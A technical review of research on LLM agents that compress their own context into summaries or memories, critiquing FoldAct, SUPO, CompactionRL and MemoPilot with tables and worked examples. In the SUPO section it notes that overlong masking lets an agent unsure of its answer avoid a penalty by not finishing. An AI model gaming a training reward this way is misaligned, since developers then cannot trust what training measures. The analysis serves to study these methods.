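Google's *Gemini 2.5* report (2025) describes an agent playing the video game Pokémon. The report calls it "context poisoning" when false beliefs about the game entered the agent's goals and summary. The agent could then pursue an impossible goal for a long time, because several parts of its context supported the same mistake.

Compaction can make such a mistake harder to correct. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), a model committed to a wrong answer over several turns, and its conversation was then reduced to a short memory.

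The next session began with that memory and a message that identified the error without giving the right answer. The model could still correct itself if the memory had kept the source material, but if only the conclusion was kept, without the working behind it, the model repeated the error, and stronger models did no better.

Summaries also lose true statements. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tracked 20 constraints on a software project through repeated compaction. Of these, 91% survived one round, 62% survived two and 46% survived three. The agent tended to replace the lost constraints with common defaults, such as a newer version of Python than the project required, so its later work could look reasonable while breaking the instructions.

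### Five ways to update a memory

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, separated several ways that rewriting damages a memory. The memory they studied carries over from one task to the next, while the model's weights stay fixed. GPT-5.4 received a stream of grid puzzles with correct solutions and updated a written store of lessons after each one. They then tested the model on 50 new puzzles of the same types, with the whole store in its context. The table gives the accuracy after 400 steps.

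| Memory | What the writer can do | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 38.6 |
| In-place rewriting | Read, reword and replace earlier lessons | 43.2 |
| Append-only, earlier lessons visible | Read earlier lessons, but only add new ones | 50.0 |
| Add and delete | Read, add and remove lessons, but not reword them | 64.0 |
| Append-only, earlier lessons hidden | Add lessons without reading earlier ones | 70.0 |
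| Raw trajectories | Nothing, as the solved puzzles stay as they are | 76.6 |

The two append-only versions give the clearest evidence of a loop. In both, old lessons stay as the model wrote them, and the only difference is whether the model reads them before writing the next. Hiding them raised accuracy by 20 points, for a total gain of 26.8 points over in-place rewriting. The model that solves the new puzzles still sees every lesson, so the improvement comes from the writer producing better lessons when it can't see its earlier ones.

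The evidence on rewriting is less clear. Switching from in-place rewriting to the visible append-only store raised the score by 6.8 points, but the rewriting score had a standard deviation of 6.8 over ten runs. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call rewriting the most damaging step. The add-and-delete version, which forbids only rewording, is a closer comparison, and it scored 20.8 points higher than in-place rewriting. That gain is almost the same as the gain from hiding earlier lessons, and the intermediate versions have no reported spread, so the data don't establish whether rewriting lessons or showing earlier ones does more harm.

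Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining 6.6-point gap between hidden lessons and raw trajectories to information lost when the model first turns a solution into a lesson. The format may also explain part of that gap. The raw trajectories in the table contain solutions as code, and a version with solutions in ordinary language scored 70.4, almost the same as the hidden lessons.

Hiding earlier lessons does not always help. When the model updated its memory after every eight puzzles instead of every one, accuracy at step 100 was 52% with earlier lessons hidden and 60% with them visible. Seeing earlier lessons can help the model decide where new material belongs, and errors have fewer chances to build up when updates are less frequent. A model that can't see its earlier lessons also repeats them, and with batches of eight its memory eventually outgrew the context window.

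The damage extended to puzzles the model could already solve. On 33 of these, average accuracy over ten runs was 58.5% without a memory, 55.1% after one pass of updates and 38.5% after ten. Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by less than 4 points, so context length explains little of the drop. An automated search for a better prompt raised accuracy with a degraded memory from 47.9% to 66.3%. The prompt it found told the model to treat the memory as a tentative hint and ignore it when it conflicted with the model's own reasoning. As in the invented example above, the reader improved by relying less on the writer, although here only the prompt changed.

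As in MemAgent, the memory can't affect what the model receives next, so the experiment leaves out one way a bad memory can do harm.

### Telling a worse context from worse weights

None of these experiments trains the model, so they cannot reproduce the collapse that Shao and colleagues report. But they make a falling score during training harder to interpret, because a small change in the weights can have a much larger effect on the score once the agent reads its own mistakes.

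An invented example gives a sense of the size. Suppose that an agent makes a mistake on 2% of steps that follow a correct step and on 62% of steps that follow a mistake. Over a long episode its error rate e settles where

e = 0.02(1 − e) + 0.62e,

which gives 5%. If an update raises both probabilities by 2 percentage points, to 4% and 64%, the long-run error rate doubles to 10%. But it also reaches 10% if the update leaves the first probability at 2% and raises the second to 82%. In one case the agent has become worse at each step, and in the other it has become worse only at recovering from its mistakes. The training log would give the same long-run error rate for both.

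Developers could tell these cases apart by saving the model before and after the fall and giving both versions the same correct history, then the same history with mistakes planted in it. In the example, the first kind of damage would appear with the correct history, as a rise from 2% to 4%, and the second would appear only with the mistakes. If the agent compacts its context, developers could also give both versions the same summaries, to distinguish a decline in reading summaries from a decline in writing them.

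Training can also make a model less sensitive to mistakes in its context. Nam and colleagues used PPO on problems with planted wrong answers and improved performance in such contexts by 43 to 60% over ordinary reinforcement learning, which had not solved this sensitivity. Training an agent on its own summaries may have a similar effect, because the summaries will contain its mistakes without anyone planting them.

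## FoldAct: a reported collapse and a KL consistency loss

The mathematical argument for FoldAct does not hold, but its experiment could still show that self-written summaries make training unstable. Shao and colleagues trained a search agent with and without a penalty on the difference between how it acts given a summary and given the full history. The run without the penalty collapsed at step 173. They do not report repeating either run, and other parts of their method could have caused the collapse.

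### The agent and its two kinds of summary

Shao and colleagues started from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained the agent for two settings. In the local setting, it answers questions by retrieving documents from a fixed collection. The questions come from HotpotQA, where answers require combining facts from several articles, and PopQA, where the questions are short and factual. In the web setting, the agent searches and reads live pages and can run Python code.

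At each turn the agent decides whether to summarise. The two kinds of summary are the "think summary", which records the agent's reasoning and decisions, and the "information summary", which records facts from the documents. In the painter example, the think summary would note that the agent had ruled out the second painter, and the information summary would list the clues that fit the first. After the agent summarises, the context consists of the question and the latest summary.

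Before reinforcement learning, the model learned the format by imitation. For the local setting, Shao and colleagues took 200 successful trajectories from the training data of ASearcher, another search agent, and had a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, write the summaries. For the web setting, the larger model produced both the trajectories and the summaries. Reinforcement learning is therefore the first stage in which the agent trains on its own summaries.

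### The alleged cycle

Shao and colleagues describe the collapse as a cycle. The current policy writes a summary that omits something critical. The agent acts on the summary, fails, and receives a lower reward. The update degrades the policy, so it writes even worse summaries in the next batch.

Failure normally makes the summaries that led to it less likely, so it needs explaining why a lower reward would lead to a worse policy. Shao and colleagues suggest that this correction is too weak. If summary tokens make up 10% of the text, they contribute only about 10% of the gradient, although one bad summary can spoil the rest of an episode. A single task reward also covers both summaries and searches, which they cite as a credit-assignment problem. FoldAct has one component to address this weak signal, another for the gap between the two contexts, and a third to reduce the computation needed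 for training.

### Separate losses and hand-made rewards

FoldAct splits each response into summary tokens and action tokens, and computes a PPO objective for each category c:

L_c = E[ Σ_t min( ρ_t^c A_t^c, clip(ρ_t^c, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t^c ) ].

Here ρ_t^c is the product of the importance ratios of all tokens in that category at turn t, and A_t^c is an advantage computed from the category's own reward. Shao and colleagues add the two objectives to the consistency loss. The objectives should be maximised and the loss minimised, so the printed sum is probably missing a minus sign.

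Splitting the objective does not by itself strengthen the signal for summaries. In the first pass over a batch, all the ratios are 1, and the gradient for each category is its advantage times the sum of ∇ log π over its tokens. If both categories have the same advantage, the two gradients add up to the original gradient, and summary tokens still contribute about 10% of it. Averaging each objective over its own tokens would change the balance, but the equation does not do this, so any change in the first pass has to come from the rewards.

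A summary earns +0.2 if the agent used it and the task succeeded. It earns −0.2, which Shao and colleagues call a hallucination penalty, if the agent wrote it when there was no information to summarise. They do not specify how these rewards become advantages, but their main released training script is named after GRPO.

Under GRPO, the bonus would add very little. Suppose one of four attempts succeeds and all four contain properly grounded summaries, so the summary rewards are 0.2, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO rescales these to +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure, the same advantages that a task reward of 1 for the success would produce. The bonus does not depend on what the summary contains, so a careless summary still gets it when the episode succeeds by luck.

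The penalty adds information, but it can also reinforce the wrong summaries. Suppose all four attempts fail and one of them contains a summary written without any information. The task reward gives this group no signal. The summary rewards are −0.2, 0, 0 and 0, so the invented summary gets an advantage of −1.73 and the other three get +0.58. Training then discourages the invented summary, but it also reinforces three summaries that led to failure.

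### The consistency loss

The consistency loss compares the policy's behaviour in two contexts:

L_consistency = E[ Σ_t KL( π_θ(· | s_t) ‖ π_θ(· | h_{0:t}) ) ],

where s_t is the compressed context and h_{0:t} is the full history up to turn t. The compressed context comes first, as in KL(C‖F) in the opening section, so the loss mainly penalises choices that the full history makes very unlikely, such as searching again for the painter the agent has ruled out.

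Computing the KL divergence exactly would require the probability of every possible token at every position. FoldAct uses only the tokens the agent has already generated from the compressed context. It runs one extra forward pass over those tokens, this time preceded by the full history, and compares each token's log-probability in the two contexts. If a token that begins the second painter's name has probability 0.6 after the summary and 0.01 after the full history, the difference in log-probability is ln 60, or about 4.1. The difference is zero for a token that is equally likely in both contexts.

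This calculation mostly trains the reader. At each turn the summary in the context is fixed, and the loss changes how the model responds to it. If the summary omitted the second painter, the loss pushes the agent away from searching for him anyway, although nothing in its context would tell it why. The model can do this only by memorising something about the question or by becoming generally less inclined to make such searches. The gradient through these fixed contexts gives the earlier summary no blame for the omission, even though the alleged cycle begins with that omission. (*RECAP* gives the summary its own reward for keeping this gap small.)

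The loss also relies on behaviour under the full history being worth copying. FoldAct's agent acts on compressed contexts during training, so it gets little practice with long histories, which may contain distracting pages and its own earlier mistakes. When a summary helps the agent by leaving these out, the loss penalises the improvement.

### Why the estimator matters

In the settings that Shao and colleagues published with their code, the summary, action and consistency losses each have a weight of 1. Neither the paper nor the accompanying instructions specify two details that can change what the consistency loss does: the formula for estimating the KL divergence from the sampled tokens, and whether the code applies a stop-gradient to the full-history side, which would treat those probabilities as fixed during the update.

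FoldAct's settings use names from verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning with language models that offers several formulas for estimating the KL divergence. Let d be the log-probability of a generated token under the compressed context minus its log-probability under the full history. Then k1 is d, k2 is d²/2, and k3 is e^(−d) + d − 1. According to a comment in verl's code, k1 and k3 on average give the right KL divergence but the wrong gradient, while k2 gives the right gradient.

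To see the size of the difference, suppose the agent answers immediately with probability 0.9 after reading the summary and 0.5 after reading the full history, and otherwise searches again. The true KL divergence is 0.37. The last column of the table gives the average gradient with respect to the log-odds of answering after the summary, with the full-history probability held fixed. The true gradient is 0.20, and a positive value means training will make answering less likely.

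| Formula | Average value | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.37 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| k3 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

If the code used k1 with a stop-gradient, the consistency loss would add noise to each update but would not, on average, move the policy towards the full-history behaviour. With k3, the average gradient would be that of KL(F‖C), where the full-history distribution is the first argument. This loss heavily penalises the agent for giving very little probability to an option that is likely under the full history, so it would train different behaviour from the printed equation.

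Without a stop-gradient, the update also changes how the agent acts with the full history. In the example, it would raise the probability of answering given the full history from 0.5 towards 0.9. The loss would fall because the agent with all the evidence had learned to act more like the agent without it. With k1, the update would, on average, change only how the agent acts with the full history. *RECAP*, which uses a similar term in the same direction, applies a stop-gradient to the full-history side.

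### Training on half the turns

Each compaction gives the next turn a new context, so the software has to process the turns separately during training. Ordinary agents don't need this, as the developer jybsuper explains in *multiturn forward pass*. When an agent only appends to its context, the tokens of each turn stay unchanged in all later turns, so a single forward pass can cover the whole episode.

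FoldAct reduces computation by dropping each turn from the loss with probability 0.5. This makes the gradient noisier, but every summary can still contribute, so random dropping doesn't systematically exclude summary writing from training as a permanent mask on summary tokens would. However, one of the paper's diagrams shows later turns as an example of those kept in the loss. If the code favoured later turns, early summaries would get less training.

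In the web setting, Shao and colleagues compared this version with one that trained on every turn. With half the turns dropped, the score rose from 45.7 to 46.1 on WebWalker and from 14.3 to 15.2 on the Chinese version of BrowseComp. It fell from 46.3 to 45.0 on GAIA, from 35.4 to 32.9 on XBench-DeepSearch and from 8.4 to 8.3 on the English version of BrowseComp. Because the results are mixed and have no error bars, they show no clear loss of accuracy.

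The consistency loss is much more expensive than the rest of the method. Shao and colleagues measured the following on 16 GPUs:

| Training | Seconds per step | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Full history at every turn | about 4,847 | Over 441 (ran out of memory) |
| Half the turns, with consistency loss | 933.70 | 405.85 |
| Half the turns, without consistency loss | 97.75 | 84.90 |

Adding the loss makes each step take 9.6 times as long and raises peak memory almost fivefold, because the extra pass has to process the long histories that compaction removed. The full history must also fit in the model's context window, so the loss is hardest to compute on the long tasks that need compaction most.

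Shao and colleagues report that FoldAct is 5.19 times faster than a baseline that processes the full history again at every turn. For an agent that takes ten turns and adds 1,000 tokens at each, that baseline processes 55,000 tokens, while the single pass that jybsuper describes would process 10,000. An ordinary agent that keeps its full history could therefore train much faster than the baseline in the table.

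### What happened in the two runs

The evidence for the collapse consists of two curves, response length and "actor KL loss". The run without the consistency loss began to produce long, repetitive responses after step 50. Its KL loss was unstable, and Shao and colleagues date the collapse to step 173. In the run with the consistency loss, responses stayed at about 1,200 to 1,400 tokens and the KL loss remained stable.

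The FoldAct paper attributes the unstable KL to the gap between the compressed and full contexts, but it does not define the KL curve. In verl's guide *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, the actor's KL loss measures the distance between the trained policy and a fixed reference policy. If FoldAct's curve follows this convention, it tracks how far the model had moved from its starting point, not the gap between contexts. If the curve instead shows the consistency loss, the run trained to reduce that loss should have lower and steadier values. Under either reading, the curve does not show that the summaries caused the instability.

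Shao and colleagues publish no curve for reward or summary quality, the two quantities that link the steps of their cycle. They do print one pair of summaries for a question about the year in which Guns N' Roses performed a promotional song for a film. Both summaries identify the film as *End of Days* and describe its main character, but neither gives the year. The summary from the model with the consistency loss is shorter and states that the band performed the song. The other adds a note about an earlier search and the title of a song from the soundtrack. Shao and colleagues call the extra detail redundant, but a record of past searches can keep an agent from repeating them. The example shows that one model wrote more, but not that its summaries had lost what the agent needed.

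The final scores are mixed. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of answers identical to the reference, and F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words.

| Model | HotpotQA F1 / EM | PopQA F1 / EM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 32.8 / 15.7 | 26.3 / 21.4 |
| The same model with examples in its prompt | 36.6 / 18.8 | 30.7 / 24.4 |
| ASearcher | 41.5 / 22.7 | 29.9 / 25.3 |
| FoldAct without consistency loss | 34.9 / 26.7 | 33.3 / 29.2 |
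| FoldAct with consistency loss | 38.5 / 29.5 | 32.9 / 29.0 |

On HotpotQA, the consistency loss goes with a gain of 3.6 points in F1 and 2.8 in exact match. On PopQA, the version without it is slightly ahead on both measures. (The paper's text gives 28.8 instead of 29.0 for the last exact-match score, which does not affect the comparison.)

The version without the consistency loss beats the original Qwen model on all four measures and ASearcher on three. A model that had collapsed into repetition should not do this well. Shao and colleagues do not say which checkpoint they tested, but it may well come from before the collapse. If so, it may also have had fewer training steps than the version with the consistency loss, which could explain some of the gap on HotpotQA.

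The comparison also omits the agent's score after imitation and before reinforcement learning, so readers can't tell how much either run improved it. The larger model's examples could have taught the agent to give short, exact answers, which would raise exact match even if reinforcement learning had contributed little.

### One run of each kind

Shao and colleagues don't report repeating the runs with different seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run), and they don't report the learning rate or batch size. A single pair of runs is weak evidence when collapse depends partly on chance.

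*Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) shows how much collapse can vary between runs, though it studied a different kind of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn a model of their environment and no language model is involved. Five of eight runs with identical code and different seeds collapsed. In another comparison, a run with the same seed collapsed on one type of graphics card but not on another.

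If FoldAct's agent had a five-in-eight chance of collapse with or without the consistency loss, about 23% of paired runs (5/8 × 3/8) would show the published pattern of collapse without the loss and no collapse with it. The five-in-eight rate comes from a very different system, so 23% is only an illustration, but it would be far too high to rule out luck.

At the published speeds, 173 steps take 4.7 hours without the consistency loss and 45 hours with it. Nine runs without the loss would have taken less time than one run with it, and would have shown whether the collapse was typical.

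### No run with the full history

Even if the collapse happened in every run, that would not show that summaries caused it. To test this, Shao and colleagues would need to train an agent with the same data and settings but let it keep its full history. If that agent also became repetitive around step 50, replacing the context with summaries could not be the main cause.

*Accordion-Thinking* (2026) includes a comparison of this kind for a model that summarises its own reasoning on a problem. In one version of training, the model continues from only the question and its summaries, in another it keeps all the earlier text, and a mixed version trains it both ways in each step. Under mixed training, the gap in accuracy between working from summaries and working from the full text eventually disappeared. The tasks differ from web search, but the design separates the effect of losing text from that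 of reinforcement learning in general.

FoldAct includes training with the full history only in its table of computing requirements, where it ran out of memory. Memory may not be an obstacle on the local task, where contexts averaged 1,892 tokens, about 65% of their uncompressed length. The full histories would therefore have averaged roughly 2,900 tokens. Even for web episodes of more than ten turns, they would have averaged about 13,000. An agent that keeps its full history could also use a single forward pass per episode.

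A simple version of this control would remove the summaries, along with their rewards and separate objective. A closer comparison would let the agent write summaries and receive rewards for them, but leave the old text in the context. Any difference from the ordinary run would then come from deleting the old text, since nothing else would change.

### Other ways to explain the collapse

Both runs used FoldAct's other components, which could have made training unstable before the consistency loss had any effect. One possible cause is the product of importance ratios. If an earlier pass over the batch makes each token in a 500-token response 1% more likely, the product is about 145. Clipping stops the update if the response has a positive advantage. But PPO does not clip ratios above 1 + ε when the advantage is negative, so the gradient becomes about 145 times as large. The policy then moves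 sharply away from that response, which may damage other behaviour that depends on the same weights.

This problem can arise whether or not the response contains a summary, but only if the code implements the equation as printed. If the code instead uses one ratio per token, as PPO normally does, the ratios in this example are only 1.01.

The summary rewards are another possible cause. As in the example with four failures, they can reinforce summaries from unsuccessful attempts. They also treat short and long summaries the same, so they would not stop summaries from growing. Because the bonus applies at each turn with a used summary, a successful episode with more summaries may earn a larger total bonus, depending on how the code combines the rewards. This would encourage the agent to write more text.

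Both runs had these devices, so the devices alone cannot explain why only one run collapsed. But they may have caused an instability that the consistency loss suppressed. The loss adds another gradient to every update, which can offset or outweigh a harmful one from the rewards. If that happened, the loss was acting as a general regulariser, a term that keeps training stable by restraining how the model changes, and a different restraint might have worked as well. An obvious alternative to test would be an ordinary KL penalty towards the starting model, which avoids the pass over the full history.

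A model that produced the same phrase in every context would have a consistency loss of zero, because it would behave identically with the summary and with the full history. The loss therefore does not directly penalize repetition and can help only by keeping the model from reaching that state. Its success in one run does not show how it did so.

The shorter responses in FoldAct may also be a direct effect of the loss rather than a sign that it broke a cycle of worsening summaries. *RECAP* found that a similar loss term shortened summaries, even though its baseline, trained for 150 steps without the term, had no reported collapse.

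## SUPO, CompactionRL and MemoPilot: training on task reward without a consistency term

Agents can learn to write their own summaries from the task reward alone, with no consistency term or KL penalty. SUPO trained search and function-calling agents this way in 2025, and CompactionRL trained coding agents this way in 2026. Neither paper reports a collapse of its complete method. Both treat a summary as an action and focus on credit assignment, meaning how much credit or blame each token should get for the final result. In a weaker version of SUPO that penalised unfinished attempts, the agent stopped succeeding with summaries. MemoPilot trains a model to write notes for a game-playing agent, and a weaker version often collapsed in training when the notes were rewarded for the results of all later games instead of only the next one.

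### One advantage for the whole attempt

SUPO is a version of GRPO in which the policy makes eight attempts at each question. Once the context reaches 95% of the window, the software drops the latest tool call and its result, then prompts the policy to summarise. Dropping them prevents a long page from taking up the space needed for the summary. An attempt ends when the policy answers, takes 100 steps, or fills the window again after reaching its limit on summaries.

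Lu and colleagues give every token in an attempt the same advantage, whichever segment it is in and whether it belongs to a search or a summary. They clip each token's importance ratio at 0.80 and 1.28 and average the objective over all the tokens in the group.

They compute the average reward over attempts rather than segments, which matters when attempts differ in length. If one attempt succeeds after three segments and seven fail within one, the average reward over attempts is 0.125 and the success gets an advantage of +2.65. Counting each segment as a separate sample would raise the average to 0.3 and lower the advantage to +1.53, so training would reinforce long successes less. When Lu and colleagues counted segments separately, accuracy fell from 53.0% to 49.0% on search questions and from 47.7% to 42.1% on function calling.

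The table compares SUPO with ordinary GRPO, where the agent must finish each task within one context window. CodeGym turns programming problems into long series of function calls. BrowseComp-Plus contains search questions over a fixed collection of documents, and SWE-bench Verified contains real bugs from Python projects. The SWE-bench result comes from Lu and colleagues' 2026 poster.

| Task | GRPO: window | GRPO: accuracy (%) | SUPO: windows | SUPO: accuracy (%) |
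|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGym | 32K | 44.5 | 8 × 4K | 47.7 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 64K | 39.0 | 3 × 64K | 53.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 32K | 48.0 | 10 × 32K | 55.0 |

The two agents could use the same total amount of text only on CodeGym, where the gap is four problems out of 128. On the other two tasks SUPO's agent could also work for longer, so the gains don't measure the quality of its summaries alone. Comparing the agent with itself before training is more useful for the question of collapse. SUPO raised its accuracy from 32.8% to 47.7% on CodeGym and from 31.0% to 53.0% on BrowseComp-Plus. On SWE-bench, with up to nine summaries per attempt, accuracy rose from 46.8% to 55.0%.

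The task reward also changed what the summaries contained. In one CodeGym problem, the agent has to count the pairs of students in which the second is taller than the first, comparing one pair at a time. Before training, its summary gave the count so far but not which pairs it had checked, so it could not continue properly in the next segment. After training, the summary also recorded the last pair checked and the next one to check, although the agent was not rewarded specifically for including them.

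### Attempts that run out of room

SUPO leaves an attempt out of the update if the attempt reaches the limit on steps or summaries without giving an answer. Lu and colleagues call this overlong masking. Without it, such an attempt counts as a failure, and all its summaries, including good ones, get a negative advantage.

In an invented group of eight attempts, four finish in the first window, two of them correctly. The other four summarise, and one of these gives the right answer while three run out of room. Each success gets an advantage of +1.29 and each failure −0.77. The attempts that summarised average −0.26 and the others +0.26, so training discourages summarising, although the only attempt that summarised and finished was correct. The mask removes the three unfinished attempts, so the only remaining attempt with a summary is the correct one, which gets +1.29.

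When Lu and colleagues trained a version without the mask, the agent's use of summaries collapsed on both CodeGym and BrowseComp-Plus. More attempts finished within a single window, and the success rate of those that did summarise fell to zero. They stopped the search run after three of its five planned passes over the data. Even so, this agent answered 44.0% of the held-out search questions, more than before training and more than the GRPO agent, so it had not lost its general ability. This failure is closer to the trap described earlier, in which a reader stops relying on summaries, than to FoldAct's repetitive output.

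With the mask, SUPO no longer follows the unbiased gradient from its own theorem, because it ignores attempts that fail by running out of room. An agent that is unsure of its answer can avoid a penalty by not finishing, whereas a wrong answer in the example gets an advantage of −0.77. Because the group average still includes the masked attempts, the five remaining advantages in the example add up to +2.32 instead of zero, which pushes up the probability of the finished attempts overall.

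kalomaze, in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, objects to masks of this type for the same reason. In a handful of small runs on mathematics problems, some collapsed or degraded and others had not yet done so, with no simple relation to the batch size. So a mask that prevented one collapse in SUPO may contribute to a different one elsewhere.

### How CompactionRL trains a coding agent

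In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) first measured how much summaries matter to a coding agent. They kept GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model with 30 billion parameters, as the agent and changed only the model that summarised its work. The agent solved 49.0% of a set of SWE-bench Verified tasks with the worst of three summarisers, 50.5% with its own summaries and 55.5% with the best.

Their training method starts compaction when the space left in the context falls below a threshold:

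C − |h_t| < T.

C is the size of the window, |h_t| is the length of the history, and T is 10,240 tokens. With a window of 80,000 tokens, the agent therefore summarises when the history reaches about 70,000 tokens. The new context contains the system prompt, the summary and the last two turns word for word. The agent can compact up to three times per task.

All segments share the final task reward, which depends only on whether the solution is correct. FoldAct gives summaries a separate reward. Li and colleagues decided against this because a hand-designed measure may not reflect which details the agent will need.

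CompactionRL also replaces GRPO's group of attempts with a single attempt per task and a critic. A group has to wait for its slowest attempt, and compaction makes attempts vary more in length. In its system, the weights keep changing during that wait, so the data go out of date. The critic starts as a copy of the policy, trains alone for 50 steps, and then gets two updates for each update of the policy.

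The policy's loss is an average over tokens:

L = −(1/|M|) Σ min( ρ Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â ),

where M is the set of all tokens in the batch that the policy wrote, ρ is a token's importance ratio and Â its advantage. The alternative is to average within each segment first. A summary of 500 tokens would then count as much as 8,000 tokens of coding, so each summary token would have 16 times the weight. An attempt with more compactions would also count for more than one with fewer.

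### Discounting across three segments

The critic produces advantages through generalised advantage estimation (GAE). At each token, the prediction error is

δ_t = r_t + γV(x_{t+1}) − V(x_t),

where r_t is the reward, V(x_t) is the critic's estimate in context x_t and γ is the discount factor. The advantage of a token is the sum of the prediction errors from that token onwards, with each further token reducing the weight by a factor γλ. The parameter λ is slightly below 1.

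CompactionRL processes each segment separately and places the final reward at the end of every one. Without a correction, a summary written early in the task would look as if success came immediately after it. Li and colleagues therefore multiply each segment's advantages by a factor that depends on the number of tokens the policy wrote later:

Â_{s,i} = (γλ)^{N_{>s}} · A^loc_{s,i}.

Here A^loc is the advantage of token i computed within segment s, and N_{>s} is the number of trained tokens in all later segments.

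In an invented task with one compaction, the agent writes 8,000 tokens of work, a 500-token summary and another 4,000 tokens of work, and then succeeds. The summary counts as its own segment, so there are three. CompactionRL sets γ = 1 and λ = 1 − 1/(1.5l), where l is the response length. If l is the full 12,500 tokens, λ is about 0.99995. If the critic estimates a 40% chance of success at the end of each segment, the last token of each has a local advantage of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

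| Segment | Tokens | Later tokens | Factor | Advantage of last token before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stretch of work | 8,000 | 4,500 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Summary | 500 | 4,000 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Second stretch of work | 4,000 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The correction reduces the credit for the summary by about a fifth. Because λ is close to 1, most of each advantage is the real outcome minus the critic's estimate. This limits the bias that can arise when a critic's only input is a summary.

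Li and colleagues acknowledge that the correction only approximates GAE over the whole task. Exact GAE would carry prediction errors from later segments back to earlier ones, which would prevent the software from processing the segments in parallel. The approximation loses some information about individual summaries. Suppose the critic's estimate falls from 0.4 to 0.2 when the summary replaces the old context. That drop suggests the summary left out something useful. Exact GAE would immediately subtract 0.2 from the summary's advantage, whereas CompactionRL compares the summary only with the final result.

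### Results on coding tasks

The main experiments used GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues first trained on examples from a stronger model. They tested it on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, 89 tasks that an agent solves by typing commands. Every agent in the table could compact its context during testing, including the one trained without reinforcement learning.

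| Training of GLM-4.5-Air | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| SUPO-style training | 61.8 | 21.3 |
| CompactionRL without token-level loss | 60.0 | 21.3 |
| CompactionRL without the correction across segments | 63.0 | 22.5 |
| CompactionRL with summary tokens left out of the loss | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| Complete CompactionRL | 66.4 | 26.2 |

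The full method gained 6.6 points on SWE-bench (about 13 tasks) and 4.9 points on Terminal-Bench (about four tasks). The scores are averages over three tests of the same trained model, with standard deviations of up to 2.8 points, so smaller differences between rows may be noise. Li and colleagues also repeated the full training with two other seeds and saw similar performance.

CompactionRL's result without token-level loss doesn't support FoldAct's argument that summary tokens receive too little of the gradient. Averaging the loss by segment instead gives each summary token much more weight, and it removed almost all of CompactionRL's gain. This isn't a clean test of the argument, because averaging by segment also gives more weight to attempts with many segments.

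CompactionRL also compares training with and without compaction, which FoldAct does not. Li and colleagues trained the same model without compaction, using a 160,000-token window that they considered long enough to keep the whole history. It scored 64.0% on SWE-bench and 22.1% on Terminal-Bench when tested with that window. The agent that trained on its own summaries did slightly better, at 66.4% and 26.2%, so replacing the history with summaries did not worsen the outcome of training.

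### When training leaves the summaries out

The version that leaves summary tokens out of the loss tests FoldAct's cycle where its theoretical basis is firmest, because the reward never directly corrects the policy's summaries. GLM-4.5-Air's summaries did drift, becoming shorter during this training, whereas they became longer and more detailed with summary tokens in the loss. The agent still improved from 59.8% to 64.5% on SWE-bench. Most of the complete method's gain on that benchmark therefore did not depend on training the summaries, although almost all of its gain on Terminal-Bench did.

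GLM-4.7-Flash showed a similar pattern with a larger gap. When training left out the summary tokens, it scored 12.4% on Terminal-Bench, about seven tasks fewer than the complete method's 20.2% and slightly below its 13.5% before reinforcement learning. On SWE-bench, it rose from 50.5% to 54.5% without summary training and to 56.0% with it. Li and colleagues show the shrinking summaries only for GLM-4.5-Air, so shorter summaries may not explain Flash's low Terminal-Bench score.

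Neither model collapsed or entered a spiral of falling rewards, but with an uncorrected writer the agent improved less than it could have, and on one benchmark it didn't improve at all. The drift towards short summaries differs from FoldAct's collapse, in which responses grew long and repetitive. In the complete CompactionRL, summaries and reasoning both grew longer while scores rose, so growing length alone doesn't indicate a collapse.

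To check whether the longer summaries were better, Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 grade summaries from 79 tasks on a scale from 0 to 5. The average was 3.52 for CompactionRL and 3.30 for a model trained without compaction (95% interval for the difference, 0.02 to 0.42). Scores from 0 to 2 made up 11.9% of the grades for CompactionRL and 22.2% for the other model. In one bad summary, the model trained without compaction reported an old database failure as the current state of the tests, although a later run had succeeded. After compaction, the agent kept debugging a problem that no longer existed, and it failed the task.

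### Use in commercial models

Li and colleagues did this work as interns at the Chinese company Z.ai, which used CompactionRL in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai switched from GRPO to PPO with a critic for GLM-5.2 because it was splitting long attempts into pieces. Cassano and Rush explain in *Training Composer for longer horizons* that the coding tool company Cursor also includes self-written summaries in the reinforcement learning of its Composer model.

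Companies probably wouldn't build products on a method that usually made training collapse, but we can tell little from a finished product about how many runs failed or what else kept training stable. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, the training data and methods specific to GLM-5.2 are undisclosed.

### A memory writer that collapsed

Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Player to Master*, report a collapse that they trace to credit assignment. Their model, MemoPilot, writes notes about an opponent in rock-paper-scissors or limit Texas hold'em poker. After each game, it reads that game's record and its previous notes, then writes new ones. A second model, with fixed weights, plays the next game with the notes in its context.

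Cai and colleagues reward each set of notes with the result of the next game only. To compute the advantage, they subtract the group's average result for the same game. They compared this with a cumulative reward, which adds up the results of all later games in the episode. Training with the cumulative reward often collapsed after a certain number of steps, while training with the next-game reward was much more stable. The table gives the player's average result per game, in chips, over five games of poker.

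| Notes | Chips per game |
|---|---|
| None | −1.36 |
| From the model before training | −0.23 |
| After training with cumulative reward | 0.61 |
| After training with one-step reward | 2.03 |

The score of 0.61 is still better than before training, so it probably doesn't come from a fully collapsed model.

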